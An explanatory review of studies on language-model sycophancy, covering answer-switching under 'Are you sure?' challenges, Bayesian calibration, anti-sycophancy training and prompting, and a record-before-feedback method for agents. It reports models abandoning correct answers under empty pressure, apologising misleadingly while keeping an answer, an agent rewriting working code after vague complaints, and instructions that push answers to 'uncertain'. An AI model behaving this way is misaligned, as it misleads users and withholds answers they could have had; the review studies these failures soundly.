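*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) found that ten models changed 46% of their answers on average after challenges such as "Are you sure?", and that their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models generally became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of review.

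Neither experiment measured how much the models' confidence should have changed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by telling models exactly how reliable the criticism was. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

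Gemma then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the runs, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They asked Gemma 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

When a question has two possible answers, an ideal reasoner should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its own. Disagreement from an adviser that is right 50% of the time should therefore change nothing, since the adviser is no better than a coin flip. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it switched far more readily than an ideal reasoner would. It was more likely than not to change its answer unless its initial confidence was above about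 77% with a 50% adviser, 92% with a 60% adviser or 96% with a 70% adviser. On average, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement raised it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

After contrary advice, Gemma changed 39.2% of its answers when they were visible, compared with 85% when they were hidden. Its confidence in visible answers also rose when the advice was blank, even though the only information added was its own earlier answer. Gemma wasn't simply copying what it saw, because in a separate task about even and odd numbers, it usually corrected the wrong answer when the researchers substituted one for its own. The bias towards the visible answer disappeared when they told Gemma that the answer came from another model.

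Seeing its first answer boosted Gemma's confidence, but after allowing for that boost, the researchers found that it still reacted to disagreement about twice as strongly as it should have. The two errors largely cancelled, leaving its final confidence only about 0.09 too high on average. Anyone who looked at that figure alone might have thought Gemma was weighing the advice fairly well.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't explain the whole pattern, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and seeing its own answer shouldn't make it less likely to change that answer. Their argument is reasonable, but the advice came from another model, so the experiment didn't test how Gemma responds to a user it might be trying to please. The experiment does show that a model can be both too sensitive to criticism and too attached to its own answers.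 GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also had both faults, while a small DeepSeek model ignored the advice.

### Apologising and keeping the answer

Users say many things besides "Are you sure?". Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, compared how 14 models responded to six kinds of challenge:

- a denial of the claim ("That's completely false")
- a complaint that the claim has no basis
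- an attack on the model's competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- an appeal to established knowledge
- a denial that the model is qualified to give advice
- a warning that the advice could cause harm

Each challenge came in mild, medium and strong wording. The questions asked for facts, explanations or advice in seven fields, including health, law and history, and the researchers left out combinations that made no sense. They reused each first reply for every challenge to it, so differences between the later replies came from the challenge. Another language model classified the resulting 32,340 replies.

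The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, modified it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Remarks such as "Your reasoning is flawed" had little effect on average. After such remarks, models kept their claims 1.8 percentage points less often than overall on factual questions, and about as often as overall on explanations and advice. Complaints that a claim had no basis made models slightly more likely to keep it, perhaps because they responded by giving their reasons.

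Models varied widely around these averages. After a flat denial of a factual claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its answer 22.8 points more often than its own average, and DeepSeek 7B kept its answer 25 points less often than its own. Larger models didn't consistently keep their answers more often than small ones.

Whether a model validated the user or apologised was a poor guide to whether it changed its answer. The models validated the user in 85% of replies and apologised in about a third, but 59% of the apologies accompanied an unchanged claim. In one example, a model said the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and the user replied that this didn't seem correct. The model agreed with the user, apologised for the error, and repeated the same date. As challenges became stronger, the share of replies containing an apology rose from 22.5% to 42.4%.

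That reply about the Berlin Wall would pass a test that only checks whether the answer changed, but users could reasonably take its apology as a correction and be left unsure what the model's answer was. *FIGS* similarly criticises SycEval for not penalising a right answer that comes with unwarranted praise.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether models give way for good reasons, because few of their factual answers needed correcting. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, which leaves roughly 40 wrong answers among the 980 that the 14 models gave. They present their work as a description of behaviour, not a measure of quality. The labels are also rough. When judging whether a reply kept, modified, abandoned or replaced the claim, the classifying model agreed with a human expert on 71% of replies, and two human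 experts agreed with each other on 69%.

### Empty challenges and supplied answers

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the user's disagreement from any answer the user supplies. In the most detailed experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave brief answers to 200 trivia questions and then received different follow-up messages. The published changes and final accuracies imply that 119 of its first answers were right and 81 were wrong. With these totals, readers can calculate how many right answers stayed right or became wrong after each message, and how many wrong answers stayed wrong or became right.

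| Follow-up message | Right, kept | Right, dropped | Wrong, corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 107 | 12 | 4 | 77 |
| Empty challenge ("I think that's wrong") | 48 | 71 | 12 | 69 |
| Plain statement of the right answer | 109 | 10 | 57 | 24 |
| Plain statement of a wrong answer | 42 | 77 | 1 | 80 |

When challenged without a reason, the model dropped 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. It had no new information and little opportunity to look for any. Tran describes the result as more like added randomness than an update.

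When the user simply stated the right answer, the model corrected 70% of its mistakes. But when the user stated a wrong answer just as plainly, the model abandoned 65% of its right answers (bottom row), so the corrections alone are not good evidence of rational updating. A user's word is some evidence, and the model had no information about which users to trust. Still, its existing knowledge seems to have given it little protection against false suggestions.

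Tran also tested evidence from real documents. Four models received a single retrieved sentence about questions they had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. They corrected 67–76% of these mistakes when the sentence contained the right answer, and 2–12% when it didn't. On questions they had got right, a sentence without the answer made them drop 22–70% of their correct answers. Those sentences often gave no reason to change an answer, so material that looks like evidence can make a model change its answer, just as an empty challenge can.

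### Longer replies

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports a more favourable result with a similar challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and varied how much the model could write before giving its final answer. The limits are in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A few sentences take about 96 tokens, and several paragraphs take about 1,024.

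| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
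| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When given room for longer replies, the Qwen models corrected about two to four times as many of their mistakes, but they didn't get better at keeping right answers. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B abandoned more of its right answers than before.

Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps overall. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model drops, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

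(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is less than c/(c + k). For the invented models, the break-even point is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, for Model A and 0.5/0.6, or 83%, for Model B. Both started at 70%, so the challenge lowered Model A's accuracy and raised Model B's. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6% on ARC-Challenge, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and its accuracy dropped by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

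The rule is stricter for accurate models, because they have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. A model that gets 96% of questions right and corrects half of its mistakes after a challenge can abandon at most about 2% of its right answers before its overall accuracy falls.

Lee also tested whether dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones come from a single tendency to change answers. A classifier learned to tell corrected mistakes from uncorrected ones using the model's internal activity just after the challenge. When replies were short, it also helped predict which right answers the model would drop, even after Lee controlled for the model's initial confidence. It didn't improve the prediction when replies were long. So the two behaviours seem to be linked when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can.

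### How far the two results can be reconciled

Reply length explains part of the difference between Lee and Tran. Tran's follow-ups mostly asked for brief answers and never asked for reasoning, and Tran says the results don't rule out that models could correct their mistakes by reconsidering step by step. Under those conditions, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 15% of its mistakes after an empty challenge, which is between the 12.3% and 21.8% that the two larger Qwen3 models corrected on MMLU with short replies.

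But Tran's model also dropped 60% of its right answers, while none of Lee's models dropped more than 20%, whatever the limit. Longer replies didn't reduce that share much in Lee's tests, so there is little reason to think they would have kept Tran's model from dropping so many. If a longer reply had let it correct 43% of its mistakes, as Qwen3-4B did on MMLU, but it had still dropped the same 71 right answers, it would have finished with 83 right answers out of 200, down from 119.

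The format of the questions may explain more. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so a model that doubts its first choice can compare the remaining three. A model can also rework a calculation, but if it can't remember who won a prize and has no options to compare, thinking for longer may not help. The models and the wording of the challenges also differed. An experiment that varied both reply length and question format, using the same models, could separate these explanations.

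The evidence is also mixed on whether reasoning protects right answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced sycophantic switching, and did so more when the first answer was right than when it was wrong. Lee found no such protection from longer replies, but the two experiments put pressure on models in different ways. It seems safe to conclude that a model with room to reason will correct more of its mistakes, at least on some kinds of question, but it is too early to say that it will also stop dropping right answers.

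### What the right response would have been

Most of these experiments don't show exactly how much a model's confidence should have changed, because the researchers don't tell the model how reliable the user is. They challenge right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge is not evidence of an error, but the model isn't told this. Real users probably object more often when something is wrong. A model that treats a test challenge like a real user's objection could reasonably lose some confidence, and might occasionally drop a right answer in which it already had low confidence.

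This excuse doesn't cover every reversal. Abandoning an answer that is 90% likely to be right is justified only if users challenge wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones. Lee found that Qwen3-4B, even with full-length replies, dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Gemma's reaction to its adviser is even harder to defend, because it had information that the adviser was no more accurate than a coin flip.

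*BASIL* (2025) instead compares the change in a model's beliefs with the change Bayes' rule would recommend, so researchers don't need to know the right answer. It found sycophantic shifts in several models, and these shifts significantly increased errors in most of them when the models already tended to update too much. Comparing belief changes fits the definition of sycophancy more closely than counting changed answers does. The four-outcome test doesn't detect when a model lowers its confidence far too much but still gives the same answer.

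### Right answers and sound reasoning

A more basic problem is that most of these tests score only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model makes two mistakes in a calculation that cancel out, and a user tells it that its reasoning is flawed. The model checks its work, finds one of the mistakes, and corrects it. Its answer is now wrong, so the test counts the change as giving in to pressure, even though the user was right and the model's reasoning improved. If the model had ignored the user, the test would have counted that as resisting pressure.

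*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a model as knowing an answer only if the model still chooses it when the options are reordered. This test screens out many lucky guesses, but not answers that the model reaches by the same bad reasoning every time.

A correction can also be right by luck. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions with several kinds of evidence. One kind, which they call coincidental evidence, reached the right answer by guesswork or faulty reasoning. For school mathematics problems, this evidence was a wrong calculation followed by the right final number.

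GPT-3.5 got 7.8% of these problems right without help, when asked only for an answer and a confidence level. When shown a wrong calculation, it got 84.3% right, with an average stated confidence of 0.99. GPT-4o improved from 24% to 54%, while its stated confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.83, which may reflect some sensitivity to the errors. If these had been second answers after a challenge, a four-outcome test would have counted the improvement as rational updating, even though the calculations gave the models no good reason to accept their final numbers. To distinguish this from rational updating, researchers would have to mark the model's working as well as its answers, both before and after the challenge.

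## Reducing sycophancy without making a model ignore corrections

To stop a model from giving way to pressure, a developer can train it on examples of holding firm or tell it to hold firm. Either approach may also make the model reject sound corrections, since a model can resist pressure by never changing its answers, including the wrong ones.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, already said that an assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to be sycophantic and to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning. Both documents allow a model to change its mind when a user gives it a good reason. They don't specify how much weight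 a model should give to an objection without a reason, or to the same objection made for the third time.

### Training a model to hold its ground

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measures the benefit and the drawback of suppressing sycophancy separately. It calculates the rate of unsupported yielding only over questions the model first got right, and the rate of rational updating only over those it first got wrong. So in principle a model could score 0% for yielding and 100% for updating.

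The researchers tested four small open models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). To apply pressure, the user named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" To provide evidence, the researchers used a short reference note supporting the right answer. Before any training, the average rate of yielding to pressure ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the models corrected 54–64% of their mistakes after reading a note. They corrected only 40–56% when the user presented the same note as their own opinion, which one would not expect if sycophancy alone explained their answers.

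The main intervention was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. The researchers trained each model on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, on examples of accepting good evidence, or on both. The table shows the change in each rate for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. The aim is to lower yielding and raise updating.

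| Questions | Training examples | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resisting pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both kinds | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resisting pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both kinds | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both kinds | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
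| AQuA | Resisting pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both kinds | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Training the model to resist pressure removed most of its ability to use evidence on EX-FEVER but improved every measure on PopQA. Across all four models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and in nine of those 12 it made at least one kind of updating worse. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded more often after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies alone gave a similar result, reducing yielding in 13 combinations and making at least one kind of updating worse in nine of them.

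These counts include any decline as a trade-off, however small. The TruthfulQA test had only 120 questions, so the 3-point drop in the table is about two answers. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much stronger evidence of a trade-off.

Training on both kinds of example did considerably better, improving all three rates in nine of the 16 combinations and producing a trade-off in the other seven. A developer who trains only for resistance is therefore taking an avoidable risk. Agolli's warning about rewarding agreement between a model's conclusions and its self-assessments also applies here, because a model can be rewarded for keeping its answers without getting better at telling which ones to keep.

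The note always supported the right answer, though, so the researchers didn't test whether their training made models more gullible about false notes.

### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also looks for the parts of each model that contribute most to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, the 50 most important neurons for each behaviour had 32 to 45 in common, depending on the model. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The average changes in a model's internal activity after each kind of message also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated).

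Some of this similarity may arise because, in both cases, the researchers compared a conversation containing a follow-up message with one that had none. Any effect inside a model from simply reading a second message, whatever it said, would therefore appear in both measurements. An irrelevant follow-up would have been a useful control.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* provides better evidence, because the researchers removed parts of two models and measured the effect. They first estimated how much each weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model, contributed to sycophantic replies. If ℓ measures how unlikely a model is to give a reply, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by roughly −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, so a large positive value means that removing the weight should make the reply less likely. The researchers averaged this value over 512 sycophantic replies, excluded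 the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

The models became less sycophantic, even on questions and under kinds of pressure that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights. Their general abilities hardly changed. But the models became less likely to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, including claims that would have corrected a mistake. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't stopped using information in the prompt altogether.

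The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, using only replies in which a model had followed a reliable source. About a third were the same as before, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore depend on some of the same weights, but apparently not all, so it may be possible to change one behaviour without changing the other.

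The study also tested four frontier models whose weights the researchers couldn't inspect. A false claim influenced these models more when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it adopted the user's mistake. So on factual questions, much of what looks like approval-seeking may be a tendency to give unsupported claims too much weight.

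A model that seems admirably independent may just resist suggestions from any source. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus barely distinguished between the two sources, while Sonnet distinguished somewhat more but accepted most suggestions from both. Prompts that warned models about deferring to users also made them less responsive to credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

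In the formula for weighing an error report, these models use the wrong error rates for their sources. To fix that, a developer has to teach the model which messages deserve weight. Making the model less willing to change its answers in general won't work. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* calls this "a selectivity problem" and tests a remedy that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers. The remedy takes the directions in that activity associated with yielding and with updating, and removes from each the part it shares with the other. With this change, the number of settings that improved both kinds of updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small, and for Qwen3-8B the best setting corrected about one extra mistake. The paper describes this work as a preliminary exploration, which seems fair.

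### Telling a model not to agree

Prompting takes less work than training, but it can have the same side effect. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real searches, and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. In some prompts, the user said which answer they believed. Others added an instruction not to go along with the user's view unless the facts supported it.

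The table shows how that extra instruction changed the percentage of right answers, compared with a prompt that only stated the user's belief.

| Model | Reasoning | User wrong | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Off | +2.7 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-Plus | On | +7.2 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | −3.2 | −6.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Off | −4.3 | −10.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | On | −4.5 | −3.6 |

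When the user was right, the instruction lowered accuracy in every case. When the user was wrong, it raised accuracy only for Qwen. With reasoning on, the instruction improves Qwen's overall accuracy only if users are wrong more than about 48% of the time.

Most of the lost correct answers became "uncertain" rather than wrong. For example, when the user was right and Doubao wasn't using reasoning, the instruction raised its uncertain answers from 31.8% to 47.3% and lowered its wrong answers from 15.5% to 10.2%. That might be a good tradeoff if a wrong answer could hurt someone, but it's a poor one if the user just wants to know something the model could have told them.

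The instruction against agreeing may be only part of the cause. The same prompt also told the models to answer "uncertain" when they lacked confidence or reliable information, and the comparison prompt didn't. Liu and colleagues tested only one prompt that discouraged agreeing, so a better-worded one might do less damage.

### Writing down the evidence before reading the reply

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tries to protect good work without telling the model to be stubborn. The idea comes from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which advises people to record what they believe, and why, before they learn how a decision turned out. Here, the user's complaint plays the part of the outcome. The agent does the following:

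1. It does the task and runs whatever checks it can.
2. Before seeing the user's reply, it privately lists the main claims its work depends on. For each claim, it records a confidence between 0 and 1 and the supporting evidence, such as a passing test, or writes that the claim is a guess. It also lists the options it has rejected and why.
3. It reads the reply, works out which claims the reply concerns, and leaves the others alone.
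4. If the reply reports a specific fault in a claim with a confidence of at least 0.5, the agent checks it. If the reply is vague, the agent keeps the work and asks what went wrong.
5. If the claim's confidence is below 0.5, the agent fixes it when the reply is specific. When the reply is vague and could concern several weak claims, it asks a question first.
6. After any checks, it revises its confidence and changes only claims that are now below 0.5.

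In one coding session, a simulated user complained that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the agent to redo it. The code was correct and passed all 153 tests. Without a record, the agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. With a record that cited a passing test, it kept the code and asked which case had failed.

Bui tested whether it matters when the agent writes the record. Five of Google's Gemini models each reviewed 20 finished reports or calculations. Fifteen were good but received mistaken criticism, and the other five were flawed and received a valid correction. The table shows the combined results for all five models.

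| Method | Good drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Record written before, without confidence figures | 32 | 23 |
| Record written before, with confidence figures | 9 | 23 |

When an agent assesses its work after reading a complaint, the complaint seems to influence its assessment. Leaving out the confidence figures also made a big difference, but that version used a different rule for deciding what to change, which may explain part of the difference.

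Simply telling the models to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence worked nearly as well as the full method. In another run of the same test, the models spoiled 35 of the 75 good drafts without help, 4 with this instruction, and none with the full method. Bui also tested four models on hard exam questions where half of the user's hints were right and half were wrong, and scored them by averaging the percentage of wrong hints they resisted and the percentage of right hints they accepted. The full method scored about 6 to 7 points higher than using no method, but only 0.2 to 3 points higher than the simple instruction. The instruction already distinguishes new evidence from mere disagreement, which seems to provide most of the benefit.

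### When the record does not help

Keeping a record can make a model hold on to a bad guess as easily as a good result. On financial questions where more than 70% of the replies contained helpful corrections, it lowered the share of tasks passed from 74% to 42% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 66% to 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, fell only from 86% to 84%, because its first answers were better and it lost less by keeping them. Writing the record after the reply did much less harm on these questions, the opposite of what happened with the reports.

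Recording too early also causes trouble in unfinished work, because the agent may commit to a draft it hasn't tested. Bui therefore tried a version that writes the record only when the agent's overall confidence is below 0.9. Across the four models tested, this version fixed 46% of bugs, compared with 56% without a record, and the share of tasks passed fell from 44% to 36%. Bui's claim in the abstract that this version fixes more real bugs than having no record was true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fixed 17 of 23 instead of 12.

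The trade-off persisted even on finished code. In a test that used hidden checks to determine whether each complaint was valid, all four models broke less working code after mistaken complaints when they kept a record, and three passed more tasks overall. But according to the published counts, the models that kept a record made no edit after 42 of 95 valid bug reports, compared with 25 of 98 without one.

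An agent can also record a complaint as if it were evidence. In one session, an agent had met all six of its goals and sensibly kept its work after a vague complaint. But when it updated its record, it wrote that the work needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, which then met only one of the six goals. Recording evidence in advance works only if the agent can tell evidence from something a user said.

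Bui works at Google and tested only Gemini models, mostly with simulated users whose mistaken complaints were short and vague. Real users often mix good and bad points in the same message, or defend a mistake with a plausible argument.

### The record and the disputed reasoning

Bui's method resembles Christensen's Independence principle, since both are meant to keep one judgement from biasing another. Independence bars an agent from using its disputed reasoning to dismiss a challenge, whereas Bui's record keeps the challenge from changing how the agent remembers that reasoning.

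Suppose the pilot writes "enough fuel, 0.99" before ground control calls about her oxygen. The call can't have influenced her note, but if she has been short of oxygen for several minutes, she was already short of it when she wrote the note. Recording a confidence level in advance doesn't make it more reliable, because it still comes from the reasoning that the warning calls into question. Models can also stick too firmly to a recorded answer, as Gemma did when Kumaran and colleagues let it see its first choice.

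Christensen would want to know how often such records are right. Suppose someone has checked 100 earlier claims that the agent recorded at 0.95 and users later disputed, and only 60 were correct. The agent should then start from 60% confidence.

If a record cites a passing test as evidence, the result doesn't depend on how confident the agent felt, and someone else can rerun the test. The result still might not settle the dispute, because an agent that misunderstood the request may have chosen a test based on the same misunderstanding. But it gives the agent a reason to keep its work other than trusting its own judgement again.

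Bui also tried a rule that made the agent keep every claim with a recorded confidence of at least 0.75, whatever the user replied. For three of the four models tested, the average of the shares of good work kept and real faults fixed fell to exactly 50%, which is what an agent would score if it never changed anything. For the fourth, it was 49.6%. Recorded confidence is a useful starting point, but it is dangerous to let an agent ignore corrections because of it.

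### Judging a single exchange

These results suggest a short procedure for an agent whose answer a user has challenged.

1. Recall what the answer rested on before the challenge, and separate what was checked from what was assumed.
2. Ask what the latest message adds. It might identify a faulty step, report a new fact, or give a counterexample or a rival answer. It might add nothing except disagreement.
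3. If it adds only disagreement, recheck the answer once by a different route. Reduce confidence as far as the user's record warrants, keep the answer if it is still the most likely one, and ask for a case where it fails.
4. If the user repeats the objection, don't count it again as though it were new. (Persistence can be weak evidence if this user usually backs down when wrong.)
5. If the message adds something that can be tested, test it, regardless of who sent it or how politely.
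6. Change only what the test undermines, and say what changed and why.

Suppose a shopkeeper plans to cut all prices by 20% for a sale and asks a model whether raising them by 25% afterwards will bring back the old prices. The model answers yes, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. She replies, "That's wrong."

Her reply gives no reason, so the model tries an example instead of repeating the multiplication. A £10 item drops to £8, and adding a quarter of £8, which is £2, brings it back to £10. Suppose the model was 99% confident, and users like her object to 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. Her objection alone should lower its confidence to about 96%, and the successful example should raise it slightly. Since the model hasn't found an error, it keeps its answer without apologising, shows her the example, and asks whether a particular price came out wrong.

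She writes back, "No, it's still wrong," which adds almost no information. If the model changed its answer now, it would be because she repeated her objection. The model can instead report that it still gets the same result and request the item and the prices again.

Then she writes, "My till drops the pence. A £9 mug was £7 in the sale, and now it's £8." The model can test this. Taking 20% off £9 gives £7.20, which the till rounds down to £7. Adding 25% to £7 gives £8.75, which the till rounds down to £8. Her counterexample is correct, so the answer to her question is no. The model should say so at once, even though it has already defended the opposite answer twice.

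The model multiplied correctly and shouldn't say otherwise. The mistake was assuming that the till would charge exact prices, which neither it nor the user had mentioned. It can explain that the two percentages cancel but the rounding doesn't, and suggest that she restore the prices from a saved list.

If she had instead written, "A £10 mug goes to £8, and then to £9.60," the model should have checked that just as carefully. It would have found that she had added 20% to the sale price instead of 25%. Her message would have been specific and easy to check but wrong, so the model should have kept its answer and shown her which step was mistaken.
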